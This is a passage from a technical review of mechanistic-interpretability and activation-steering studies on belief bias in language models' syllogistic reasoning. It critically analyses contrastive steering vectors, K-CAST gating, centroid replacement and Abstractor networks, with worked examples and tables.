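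The effect varied widely between arguments (0.66 ± 1.27), and belief is only one possible cause. "Men" may raise the score of "mortal" because the two words often occur together, even if the model doesn't represent whether men are mortal. Because the change was made in the prompt, this experiment also can't identify which layer or head caused the fall. When the researchers looked for mover heads using words instead of letters, the pattern was more complicated and noisier.

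Some models were no less accurate when the premises were false. The table shows the percentage of correct completions for some of the other models, with 90 arguments in each set.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 31 | 43 |

Only the nine-point gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B is clearly larger than chance would produce in sets of this size. The two Pythia models did somewhat better with false premises than with true ones. Three of the four models did at least as well when the arguments used letters as when they used true sentences, and Pythia-1B did one point worse, so ordinary words may make the arguments harder for reasons unrelated to belief.

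This circuit may also not matter when a model judges validity. Every argument in the study is valid, and a model can complete this form correctly just by not repeating the middle term. A model that has to answer "valid" or "invalid" has no middle term to avoid. The head in layer 11 lowers the score of whichever letter it reads, and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found something similar in heads that seemed to suppress false statements. When the true word replaced the false one, the same heads suppressed the true word, so they were probably suppressing repetition.

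### Newer evidence from related tasks

More recent component-level studies use larger models but test other kinds of reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to irrelevant content in everyday situations. People also show strong content effects in these situations. When told that coffee is on the table and that someone turns on the stove, 79% of participants recognised that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% recognised this about stew when it replaced the coffee.

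The researchers wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed a detail that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed an irrelevant one, such as a painting to a mountain. They patched each attention head's activation from every variant into the model's run on the original problem and measured how much the output changed. In Gemma-4-12B, the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content tended to be in earlier layers than those most sensitive to the relation.

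Disabling the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's and less accurate, and both effects were larger than when random heads were disabled. The heads therefore contribute to correct answers as well as errors, which makes sense for everyday problems, where knowing about things like stews and stoves usually helps. That knowledge should make no difference in a test of validity, so the finding may not carry over.

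*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) intervened on attention instead. Its task is to confirm what someone has said they believe, and models often fail when the belief is false because they check whether it is true. In one model, weakening attention from the answer tokens to the claim tokens partly restored correct confirmations and hardly affected accuracy when the task was to check facts.

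So at least some of a false claim's influence can reach the answer through direct attention to the claim. The experiment changed attention in every layer, so it shows which tokens the influence passes between but not which layers carry it. It would also be hard to repeat with syllogisms, since a model that can't attend to the conclusion can't judge whether it follows.

Two studies used the logit lens to see when models resolve a conflict. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer a rule from examples. A strong preference for one rule appeared suddenly in the late layers. At one such layer, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 when all the examples were right. With one faulty example, its probability was 0.39 and the wrong rule's was 0.22.

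*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) examined two cases in which a fallacious argument misled Llama-3.1-8B. The lens showed words unrelated to the answer up to layer 19, then "None" or "neither" from layers 20 to 25. The paper interprets this as a conflict between the argument and the model's knowledge, but two failures are too few to establish that.

A more basic limitation of the logit lens here is that it shows when an activation starts to resemble an output word, which can be long after earlier layers have determined the answer. In the four-layer model above, it would show the biased answer only after layer 4, although believability affected the verdict in layer 2.

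None of these experiments breaks activations down into sparse features, where only a few features from a large set are active at a time. Bertolazzi and colleagues recommend this as a next step. It might show whether a model has one feature for "this conclusion is false" and another for "this conclusion doesn't follow".

### Three places where belief could interfere

Belief could affect the verdict early, by changing how the model interprets the words. The model might represent "All people are blond" as something weaker, such as "Some people are blond", and then reason correctly from the altered premise. Alternatively, in corrupted inference, it might represent the premises accurately but connect them incorrectly, because the attention heads that should link them follow familiar word associations. In late competition, the model would judge validity correctly, but a separate signal that the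 conclusion is false would outweigh that judgement when it answers.

Patching could tell these accounts apart. Take a valid argument with an implausible conclusion that the model rejects, and a plausible argument of the same form that it accepts. Then copy parts of the computation from the plausible argument into the implausible one. In their simplest versions, the accounts predict the following:

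| What researchers copy | Early entry | Corrupted inference | Late competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the heads that connect the premises | Verdict corrected | Verdict corrected | No change |
| Only the choice of tokens those heads read | No change | Verdict corrected | No change |
| Output of the heads that bring the conclusion's plausibility to the last token | No change | No change | Verdict corrected |

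Under late competition, the heads that connect the premises already work properly, so replacing their output makes no difference. Under early entry, they attend to the right tokens, but those tokens contain the wrong information. The middle row separates early entry from corrupted inference only if the corruption changes which tokens the heads attend to, and the two accounts are harder to distinguish if it changes what the heads copy.

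Researchers would first have to find these heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests they can. When models write out a deduction, at most about 3% of the heads are responsible for each kind of decision, such as which premise to use next. The heads that process the facts and rules are in earlier layers, and this processing is more distributed. The study didn't vary believability. A belief-bias experiment would also need a control that patches between two equally plausible arguments, because a head's output carries information about the particular words as well as the logic.

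Nobody appears to have run this experiment on validity verdicts, so the existing evidence is indirect. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a plausibility vector can flip verdicts in late layers. This fits late competition, but it shows only that such a signal could decide the answer. The rough estimates given earlier fit less well. They suggest that the ten models in that study are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible, which a fixed push toward one answer at the end would not cause.

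Early entry could explain that difference. If a model softened the false premise of a valid but implausible argument, it would be right to reject the altered argument. But early entry cannot be the whole explanation either, because the argument about roses has only true premises, which need no softening. A model could accept that argument through early entry only by adding its own knowledge that roses are flowers as an unstated premise.

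Most likely, late competition causes errors on both kinds of conflict item, and an earlier problem with false premises causes further errors on valid arguments. If so, replacing the output of the heads that connect the premises should correct many wrongly rejected valid arguments but few wrongly accepted invalid ones.

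## Steering with contrastive vectors, fixed and chosen per argument

The model predicts its verdict from the last token of the prompt, wherever belief enters the computation, so most attempts to correct the verdict edit the activation at that token. Valentino and colleagues added a vector built from the model's right and wrong answers. Using the same vector for every argument did not help two of their eight models, so for those two they used a classifier to judge each argument and choose the steering direction. Maraia and colleagues gave the classifier more influence by moving each activation to the average for the class the classifier had chosen. One of their models then reached 97% accuracy, but it is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the model and how much from the classifier.

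### A vector from right and wrong answers

The method adapts contrastive activation addition, which *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes in its original form. A researcher gives the model a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows a trait such as flattery. The vector is the difference between the activations at the two answers, averaged over many questions. Both activations come from the same question, so its subject cancels out. The researcher also shuffles which answer is labelled "A" and which "B", so that the vector does not just capture the difference between the letters.

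Valentino and colleagues instead compared different arguments. They ran each model on 2,400 training arguments, split equally among the types, and recorded activations at the last token in the third quarter of the layers. Their vector is

Δφ = mean activation when the model was right − mean activation when it was wrong.

Steering adds αΔφ to each activation φ, with the same strength α for every argument. The researchers tried strengths between −3 and 3 on another 2,400 arguments from their set of about 16,000. The table gives each model's best result when the prompt has no worked examples. The content effect here is the averaged score described earlier, which also rises with response bias.

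| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 | 73.56 | 44.04 | 6.35 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 | 77.79 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 | 85.10 | 30.77 | 14.04 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27 | 74.13 | 32.43 | 20.83 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 83.27 | 8.46 | 1.92 | 0.6 |
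| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.67 | 77.79 | 14.42 | 12.88 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.29 | 85.29 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.85 | 89.90 | 5.39 | 0.96 | −1.5 |

Llama 3.2 1B gained 15 points of accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B gained seven. The other changes in accuracy were about two points or less, and Gemma 2 9B became slightly less accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, no steering strength did better than no steering.

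### How the researchers chose the strength

The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing α, so the "best strength" appears to be the one that did best on the test arguments. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, set aside a tenth of each dataset for such choices. All the reported strengths are multiples of 0.3, which suggests 21 candidates, including zero.

Valentino and colleagues judged "best" by the ratio of accuracy to content effect. Because zero steering was a candidate, steering could never lower a model's ratio, but it could lower its accuracy, as it did by ten points in the earlier case of Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples. A model that gave every argument the same answer would score 50%, so this one, at 31%, either tended to give the opposite of the correct answer or gave many replies that the scoring did not recognise.

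Choosing one of 21 steering strengths on the test set can easily inflate a ratio whose denominator is close to zero, though it cannot explain a gain of 15 points. The content effect score averages absolute differences, which chance keeps above zero. On 2,400 arguments, a model with 90% accuracy and no bias would still score about 1.2 on average. The steered Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.96, so some of its 468% improvement in the ratio is probably luck.

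The test set may also have been smaller than the paper states. All 32 accuracies in the main table match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,040, to within 0.01. An accuracy of 73.56% cannot come from 2,400 equally weighted answers. If the true number is 1,040, Qwen2.5-7B's gain in accuracy is 11 arguments, and an unbiased model would score about 1.8 by chance.

### How an answer direction gets into the vector

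Valentino and colleagues noticed that negative steering strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. This would happen if the vector pointed toward the answer "invalid". Adding it would make the model reject more arguments of both kinds, which would raise accuracy on invalid arguments and lower it on valid ones. Subtracting it would do the opposite. Such a fixed vector helps only a model that already accepts too many or too few arguments. The two models that "did not respond" did change their answers when steered, but losses on one kind of argument cancelled the gains on the other.

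A vector built from right and wrong answers can easily acquire such a direction. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the 1,200 valid training arguments and 50% of the 1,200 invalid ones.

| | Model answered "valid" | Model answered "invalid" | Share answered "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,080 valid arguments | 600 invalid arguments | 64% |
| Wrong | 600 invalid arguments | 120 valid arguments | 83% |

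The model answered "valid" more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones gives a vector that points partly toward "invalid". The two groups also differ in how many of their arguments are actually valid, with 64% in the top row and 17% in the bottom row.

We can work out both components in general. Let H be the share of valid arguments that the model accepts, F the share of invalid ones, and g = H − F. Let w be the average change in the activation when the answer goes from "invalid" to "valid" and the argument's true validity stays the same. Let u be the average change when the true validity goes from invalid to valid and the answer stays the same. If these changes simply add up, and if we ignore plausibility, then

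Δφ = (H + F − 1) / (1 − g²) × (u − gw).

In the example, this gives 0.48u − 0.19w. The factor H + F − 1 measures response bias. When the model accepts exactly half of all arguments, this factor is zero, and so is the whole vector. So on these assumptions, a vector meant to point toward correct reasoning is nonzero only when the model favours one answer.

The formula may also explain why some models did best when Valentino and colleagues steered them toward the average for wrong answers. A model that rejects nearly every argument is right about the invalid ones and wrong about the valid ones, so "right minus wrong" is almost the same as "invalid minus valid", and improving the model takes a negative strength. For such a model g is close to zero, so u dominates. The three runs with accuracies between 50% and 60% fit this account, with best strengths of −0.9, −1.5 and −1.2. Qwen2.5-7B fits less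 well, because it also did best with a negative strength although it was already right 89% of the time.

The method can still fail when plausibility is included. The toy model from the introduction, which has the largest possible content effect, is right about the arguments at (5, 4) and (0, 0) and wrong about those at (2, 0) and (3, 4). Both pairs average (2.5, 2), so the steering vector is zero and has no effect at any strength. The toy model errs when validity and plausibility disagree, and no single direction in its activations corresponds to disagreement. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, conclude from experiments on other behaviours that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. A real model might have a direction for disagreement, for example if conflict items left it in a recognisable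 state of uncertainty, but the results above don't show that any of these models has one.

A better-placed threshold could account for nearly all of the improvement in Llama 3.2 1B. A reasoner with no content effect, a d′ of 1.26, and a threshold so low that it accepts 98.5% of valid arguments and 82.1% of invalid ones would have an accuracy of 58.2% and an averaged score of 40. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise the accuracy to 73.6% and lower the score to 0. Llama's accuracies before and after steering matched these two to the nearest tenth of a point, and its score fell from 44 to 6. Accuracies for the four combinations of validity and plausibility would show how much of that fall occurred because belief had less influence.

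Researchers could remove the answer direction by comparing right and wrong cases separately among arguments called "valid" and among those called "invalid", then averaging the two differences. If activations were additive, the two differences would be u and −u and would cancel. Any remainder would therefore be a better candidate for a signal of faulty reasoning. The vector might still work better on some inputs than on others. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets with matched pairs and shuffled labels, and models were still often easier to steer toward one label than the other, or toward "Yes" than "No". In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

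### Choosing the sign for each argument

If subtracting the vector helps with valid arguments and adding it helps with invalid ones, the obvious remedy is to detect whether each argument is valid and choose whether to subtract or add the vector accordingly. Valentino and colleagues tried two versions of this method, called gating.

They adapted the simpler one from CAST, a method introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). CAST makes a model refuse certain requests by adding a refusal vector only when the activation meets a condition. The researcher has to choose which layer to check the condition at, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. According to the paper, results are highly sensitive to these choices.

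Valentino and colleagues steer every argument and use the condition to choose the sign. They average the training activations for valid arguments to get a condition vector ψ₊, and those for invalid arguments to get ψ₋. For a new activation φ, they compute its projection onto each condition vector, which is the part of φ that lies along that vector:

π(φ) = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ.

The cosine similarity between φ and its projection works out as

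s(φ, ψ) = |φ·ψ| / (|φ| |ψ|),

which is the ordinary cosine similarity between φ and ψ without its sign. The activation then changes as follows:

- if s(φ, ψ₊) > s(φ, ψ₋), it becomes φ − αΔφ
- otherwise, it becomes φ + αΔφ.

When the vector points toward "invalid", the first line pushes arguments that look valid toward "valid", and the second pushes the rest toward "invalid".

An average can be misleading when a class contains several clusters. Valentino and colleagues therefore introduced K-CAST, which stores every training activation with a label y of +1 for valid or −1 for invalid. It finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and takes a majority vote among them:

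ŷ = sign(sum of the k labels), and φ becomes φ − ŷαΔφ.

A small made-up example shows the difference. The new argument is valid and has the activation (6, 1).

| Stored activation | Label | Cosine similarity to (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | valid | 1.00 |
| (5, 0) | valid | 0.99 |
| (4, 2) | invalid | 0.96 |
| (3, 2) | invalid | 0.91 |
| (4, 3) | invalid | 0.89 |
| (3, 3) | invalid | 0.81 |
| (1, 5) | valid | 0.35 |
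| (0, 5) | valid | 0.16 |

The valid arguments form two clusters on either side of the invalid ones, so their average, (2.75, 2.75), is close to neither cluster. The new activation has a similarity of 0.81 to this average and 0.90 to the invalid average, (3.5, 2.5), so CAST gets the wrong sign. With k = 3, two of the nearest neighbours are valid and one is invalid, so K-CAST gets the right sign. If Δφ is (−2, 0) and α is 1, K-CAST moves the activation to (8, 1) and CAST moves it to (4, 1).

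Valentino and colleagues report results for the two models that a fixed vector had not helped. The content effect score is in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 (17.50) | 81.04 (15.74) | 92.60 (4.04) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.29 (7.12) | 85.86 (4.42) | 85.28 (5.19) |

K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by almost 15 points, which a fixed vector could not do at any strength. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy hardly changed under either method, so its improved ratio comes from a slightly lower content effect score.

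The clusters in the example are plausible in practice, because arguments of the same logical form may well have similar activations. This similarity also means that a nearest-neighbour vote may match argument forms instead of detecting validity. The risk, raised earlier for probes, is greater here because the training set contains many arguments of each form. Testing K-CAST on forms absent from the stored arguments would show which it does.

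A gate can also fail when the new text differs from the stored examples in other ways. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, built a gate modelled on K-CAST and used it on questions about identifying fallacies. They stored activations from short conclusions, which the gate classified well. On the questions, it fired on 98% of tokens, and both models tested did worse. This is not an exact replication, because their gate controls whether each token is steered, whereas the original sets only the sign of the steering. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports a similar failure of the original CAST, which treated mathematics problems as harmful requests. Every model tested refused them and scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks.

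Cho and Kweon had more success on syllogisms, where the stored and test arguments came from the same source. They removed the believability direction from Qwen3-8B's activations, and its accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one correct answer out of 40. Llama-2-7B answered "no" to all 40 arguments, and steering did not change its score of 50%.

They also ran a control missing from both main steering studies. On the fallacy questions, they compared adding a direction that a classifier had learned for valid conclusions with adding a random direction of the same length. The two had almost the same effect on the models' preference for the right option, and at high strengths both reduced it. A second model accepted only 28% of a sample of the conclusions labeled valid, so the labels behind the learned direction were poor. The comparison is still worth repeating on syllogisms, where the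 labels are reliable.

### Moving activations to a class average

Maraia and colleagues use the linear probe described earlier as the gate. In their simplest method, CEN-AST, they also average the activations of the training arguments that the model judged correctly, separately for valid and invalid arguments. These averages, or centroids, are C_valid and C_invalid. For a new argument with activation a, the probe chooses a class c, and the activation becomes

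a + α(C_c − a).

The shift therefore depends on both the original activation and its class. An α of 0.5 would move the activation halfway to the centroid. Maraia and colleagues chose an α of 1, so the original activation cancels out and only the centroid remains (a + C_c − a = C_c).

Taken literally, this formula replaces the activations of every argument the probe classifies as valid with one vector, and those of every other argument with another. Maraia and colleagues use a strength of 0.85 for two more complicated methods because 1.0 would completely replace the last token's activation, but their formula for CEN-AST also replaces it completely. In practice, the replacement might be less complete. The main text defines a as the average over all the argument's tokens, so if the researchers added C_c − a to each token, the differences between tokens would remain. Later layers could also still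 read the original activations of any tokens the edit left unchanged, but the paper does not make clear whether there were any.

The edit covers several neighbouring layers, such as layers 17 to 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In English, it raised accuracy from 78.1% to 97.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 72.7% to 89.6% for Gemma-2-9B, from 64.0% to 92.5% for Mistral-7B and from 58.9% to 87.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Whose verdict is it?

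These gains may not reflect better reasoning. The probe was trained on the correct labels, and its prediction determines the direction in which each argument is steered. If the steering is strong enough to determine the answer, the model's answers will match the probe's predictions, and its accuracy will equal the probe's whether or not its reasoning improves. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy is 97.34% and the steered model's is 97.30%.

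Maraia and colleagues report a measure that bears directly on this. Steering efficiency is the steered model's accuracy on only those arguments that the probe classified correctly. They introduced it to separate failures of the steering from failures of the probe, and they treat a high value as a sign that the steering works well. But a high value is also what overwriting predicts. If p is the probe's accuracy, η the steering efficiency and r the model's accuracy where the probe is wrong, then

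overall accuracy = pη + (1 − p)r.

For Qwen-2.5-7B in English, p is 0.9734 and η is 100%, so the first term alone is 97.34%. The reported total is no higher, so r is practically zero. The model was right exactly when the probe was right. If steering had improved the model's reasoning, the model should sometimes have given the right answer even when steered toward the wrong one.

The other results are harder to interpret because most of the reported accuracies are below pη, the lowest accuracy the steered model could have.

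| Model and language | Probe accuracy | Steering efficiency | Lowest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 97.3 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English | 97.4 | 100 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 93.2 | 100 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, others | 87.1 | 98.3 | 85.6 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, others | 91.7 | 97.3 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
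| Mistral-7B, others | 80.6 | 96.9 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, others | 82.7 | 100 | 82.7 | 77.0 |

The English result for Gemma-2-9B is almost eight points too low, perhaps because of the unequal cells mentioned earlier. A copying mistake is also possible, because 72.70 appears in Gemma's results both as its unsteered accuracy in English and as its steered accuracy in Bengali and Telugu. Some of the smaller gaps could come from how the paper averages efficiency, which in English also includes reworded arguments.

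In this table, the steered model never does better than the probe, so someone who wanted only a verdict could use the probe's output and skip the steering. To be worth doing, steering would have to improve something the probe does not supply, such as the model's explanation of its verdict or its use of the conclusion in a later step.

Maraia and colleagues reply, in effect, that the ability comes from the model. They describe their methods as amplifying a latent reasoning ability, which works only if the model already has a clear internal representation of validity. This reply has some merit, because the probe's only input is the model's activations, and a linear classifier could not sort them so well if the model had not already extracted a lot from the text. Steering also does not always determine the answer. EuroLLM-9B, another model in the study, had an efficiency of only 84% in English,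 so steering it toward the correct answer often failed.

Still, in CEN-AST an external classifier, trained on the correct labels, assigns the model's activations to one of two classes and inserts the vector for that class. "Amplify" suggests instead that a signal inside the model becomes stronger and influences the verdict through the model's own computation. The reply also depends on the probe detecting validity and not just memorising which argument forms are valid.

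K-CAST is open to the same objection, but the evidence for it is weaker. K-CAST moves each activation by a fixed amount instead of replacing it, so a strong initial preference for one answer could remain. Valentino and colleagues don't report how often their gate chose the right sign, so we can't compare the gate with Llama 3.2 3B's 92.6%. Static steering avoids the objection because a vector that is the same for every argument carries no information about which ones are valid, but it produced much smaller gains in most models.

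Steering can easily overwrite a model's verdict. In late layers, the validity vector of Bertolazzi and colleagues flips nearly every verdict, including correct ones. Combining such a vector with any accurate classifier would give accurate answers even if the model could not reason at all.

Reversing the gate, so that it pushed valid arguments toward "invalid" and invalid ones toward "valid", would help to show whether steering amplifies the model's own judgement or overwrites it. If steering only amplified that judgement, the model should often keep its answer on arguments it had judged correctly and confidently. If steering overwrote it, accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B would fall from 97% to about 3%.

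In the other experiment, they would train the gate on random labels for the argument forms, as in the control suggested earlier for probes, and steer as before. The model has no latent ability to recognise an arbitrary list of forms, so if its answers followed the random labels as closely as they follow the correct ones, the method would amount to attaching a classifier to the model's output. In their work on abstract arguments, Maraia and colleagues replace the separate gate with networks that they still train using validity labels.

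## Steering toward the activations of abstract arguments

CEN-AST steers the activation of every argument that the probe classifies as valid toward the same vector, whatever the argument's form or subject. Maraia and colleagues have also tried steering each argument toward the activation the model would have for its abstract counterpart, where "All X are Y" replaces "All flowers are plants".

This method is meant for cases where only the ordinary version of an argument is available, since anyone who had the abstract version written with letters could put that in the prompt instead. The researchers run the model on pairs of ordinary and abstract arguments, train a map that predicts the abstract activation from the ordinary one, and push new activations toward the map's prediction. If this worked perfectly, the steered model would treat each ordinary argument as it treats the abstract counterpart.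 The content effect would disappear, but the model would still make whatever mistakes it makes on abstract arguments.

### The first maps

Maraia and colleagues built three such maps in their multilingual study. The feed-forward map, FFN-AST, is a small neural network that outputs the abstract activation's direction, as a vector of length 1, and the activation's length. Multiplying the two gives the predicted activation â.

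The rotational map, RRN-AST, compresses the activation to 128 numbers, rotates the result, adds a correction (the residual) and expands it to full size again. A network computes a new rotation and correction for each argument, so the map is very flexible. Although each rotation preserves lengths and angles, the map as a whole is not a simple geometric relation between words and letters. Ridge-AST is much simpler, a linear map with a penalty on large weights, and the researchers used it mainly to diagnose failures.

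They trained one version of the feed-forward and rotational maps on valid arguments and another on invalid ones, and the probe from CEN-AST chooses between them. The activation a then becomes

(1 − α)a + αâ, with α = 0.85.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English.

| Model | Unsteered | CEN-AST | FFN-AST | RRN-AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
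| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 89.6 | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 87.4 | 51.2 | 61.9 |
| Velvet-2B | 68.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 79.7 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 67.6 | 79.6 | 68.5 | 44.0 |

Neither map beat the class average in any model. In Qwen the three methods performed practically the same, while Gemma gained 7 to 9 points from the maps and 17 from CEN-AST. A verdict depends only on the class, so the extra detail in a separate target for each argument may not have helped here.

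Steering failed most clearly on Llama, which was correct only 47% of the time with FFN-AST and 55% with Ridge-AST, even on arguments where the probe had chosen the right map. (The figure for RRN-AST is 36%. With a probe accuracy of 91.7%, that would allow at most 42% overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 61.9% in the table.) Because the linear map failed too, Maraia and colleagues rule out overfitting and conclude that the relation between an argument and its abstract counterpart in Llama is too noisy to learn. In Mistral, the linear map did worse than the other two in English but better in other languages, so they think the relation is mostly linear and the flexible maps overfitted to English.

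They also cite Llama's poor accuracy on abstract arguments as support. That fact fits another explanation at least as well, in which the map predicts the abstract activations accurately but they are a poor target for steering. Suppose Llama labels most abstract arguments "invalid", including the valid ones. A map that accurately reproduced those activations would make it label nearly everything "invalid", and its accuracy would be about 50%. The FFN-AST result fits this pattern. Its accuracy is 51.2, and the published ratio of accuracy to content effect implies an averaged content effect score of 48. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 on both. To decide between the explanations, researchers could check how close the predicted activations are to the real ones on test arguments. A close match would mean that the map is accurate and the problem is Llama's own abstract reasoning.

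### How the Abstractors choose their targets

In their paper on abstract arguments, Maraia and colleagues replaced these maps with networks they call Abstractors. Each steered layer has one Abstractor, which again predicts a direction and a length. It handles both valid and invalid arguments, so no probe is needed to select a map. The English data contain 2,780 arguments in 24 logical forms, and each argument is paired with its abstract counterpart.

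Training uses two targets for each ordinary argument. The Abstractor should move toward the positive target, which has the same validity, and away from the negative target, which has the opposite validity. Both come from a pool of abstract arguments that the model judged correctly. Take the valid argument that everything with fins lives in the desert, dolphins have fins, and so dolphins live in the desert. The researchers choose its positive target as follows:

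- If the model correctly accepts the argument's own abstract counterpart, that is the target.
- Otherwise, the target is the most similar activation from another abstract argument of the same form that the model accepts.
- If the model accepts no abstract argument of that form, the target is the most similar activation from any valid abstract argument it accepts.

The negative target is the most similar activation from an invalid abstract argument, of any form, that the model correctly rejects.

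The network then minimises a sum of three losses:

(1 − cos(d, d⁺)) + 0.75 × max(0, cos(d, d⁻) − μ) + (m − m⁺)².

Here d and m are the predicted direction and length, d⁺ and m⁺ are those of the positive target, and d⁻ is the direction of the negative target. The attraction loss falls as the prediction turns toward the positive target. The repulsion loss applies only when the prediction's cosine similarity to the negative target exceeds a margin μ, which is 0 in the paper's main text and 0.2 in its appendix. The last term corrects the length, which cosine similarity does not measure.

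### Two passes and one blending step

The Abstractor reads the activation at the last token, but the steering also changes earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the prompt twice. On the first pass, nothing changes and the Abstractors compute their targets. On the second, each steered layer blends its target into every token from the start of the argument onward. The strength grows along the sequence:

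α_t = α × (t − s) / (T − s),

where t is the token's position, s is the position where the argument starts and T is the length of the prompt. The activation a at token t becomes (1 − α_t)a + α_t â.

Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens, the argument starts at token 40, α is 0.5, and each activation has two numbers. If the Abstractor predicts the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a length of 10, the target is (6, 8).

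| Token | Strength | Activation | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| 50 | 0.25 | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 60 | 0.5 | (4, −2) | (5, 3) |

For token 50, the calculation is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (6, 8) = (3, 2).

The best strengths (α) were around 0.4 to 0.6, but the edit comes closer to replacing the last token's activation than these values suggest, because the researchers steer five or six consecutive layers. At a strength of 0.5, each steered layer halves what remains of the earlier activation, so after five layers the activation that entered the first one has a weight of 1/32, or about 3%. Attention and the MLPs keep adding information at these layers, so the model's own computation still contributes something.

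### Results in English

Maraia and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation, so each third of the arguments served once as the test set while they trained on the other two thirds. The table gives bias-penalised accuracy before and after steering, followed by plain accuracy on abstract arguments without steering. The abstract-alignment ratio is the steered model's accuracy on ordinary arguments divided by the unsteered model's accuracy on abstract ones. The steered accuracies are calculated from that ratio.

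| Model | Bias-penalised, before | Bias-penalised, after | Accuracy on abstract arguments | Steered accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 83.3 | 96 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72.3 | 97.8 | 89.7 | 98 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 98 | 1.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 98 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 85.3 | 97 | 1.14 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 97.6 | 85.1 | 98 | 1.15 |

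On average, bias-penalised accuracy rose from 58.1 to 97.0. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table for some models.) Because the steered scores are so close to the steered accuracies, the remaining gap between belief-consistent and conflict items can only be around one point, which means these models have practically no content effect left on this test.

The researchers picked each model's α from ten values, using a validation set that they do not define. If it overlapped with the test arguments, the scores are a little too high, but choosing among ten strengths can't account for an average gain of 39 points. The data split matters more, because the researchers kept the share of valid arguments equal across the thirds but do not describe keeping any argument form out of training. If the 24 forms are equally common, an Abstractor is trained on about 77 examples of every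 form in the test set.

The six models do not include Llama-3.1-8B, on which the earlier maps failed. Testing it would have been informative, because the new method no longer uses an abstract argument as a target if the model gets it wrong.

### More accurate than the abstract arguments

Maraia and colleagues describe the steering as a move into an abstract, content-free reasoning space and treat accuracy on abstract arguments as an upper bound, but every model exceeded it. Gemma-2-9B gets 16% of abstract arguments wrong, but less than 2% of ordinary ones when steered. Removing content can't produce this result by itself, because a perfect imitation of the abstract activations would reproduce the errors. The researchers attribute the excess accuracy to reduced noise. A more specific explanation is that the training supplies the correct answers in two ways.

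Qwen-2.5-7B accepts only 72% of valid abstract arguments, so roughly 28% of the valid arguments in training get their target activation from a different abstract argument that the model accepts, rather than from their own counterpart. A form that Qwen always misjudges gets all its targets from other forms. The Abstractor thus learns to move valid arguments toward activations that produce the answer "valid", even when Qwen would not give that answer to the same argument written in letters.

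The other is the repulsion loss, which can push the prediction past the abstract activations. While it applies, the direction that minimises the attraction and repulsion losses together is the direction of

d⁺ − 0.75d⁻.

Suppose the positive target points along (0.98, 0.20) and the negative one along (0.98, −0.20). The best prediction is then about (0.57, 0.82), so the second component, which separates valid from invalid, is four times as large as in the real abstract activation. The result resembles a contrastive steering vector more than anything the model computes when it reads letters. This overshoot occurs whenever the two targets have a cosine similarity above the margin, as two prompts that differ in only a few words probably do. Comparing real Abstractors' predictions with actual abstract activations would show how far they overshoot, which is currently unknown.

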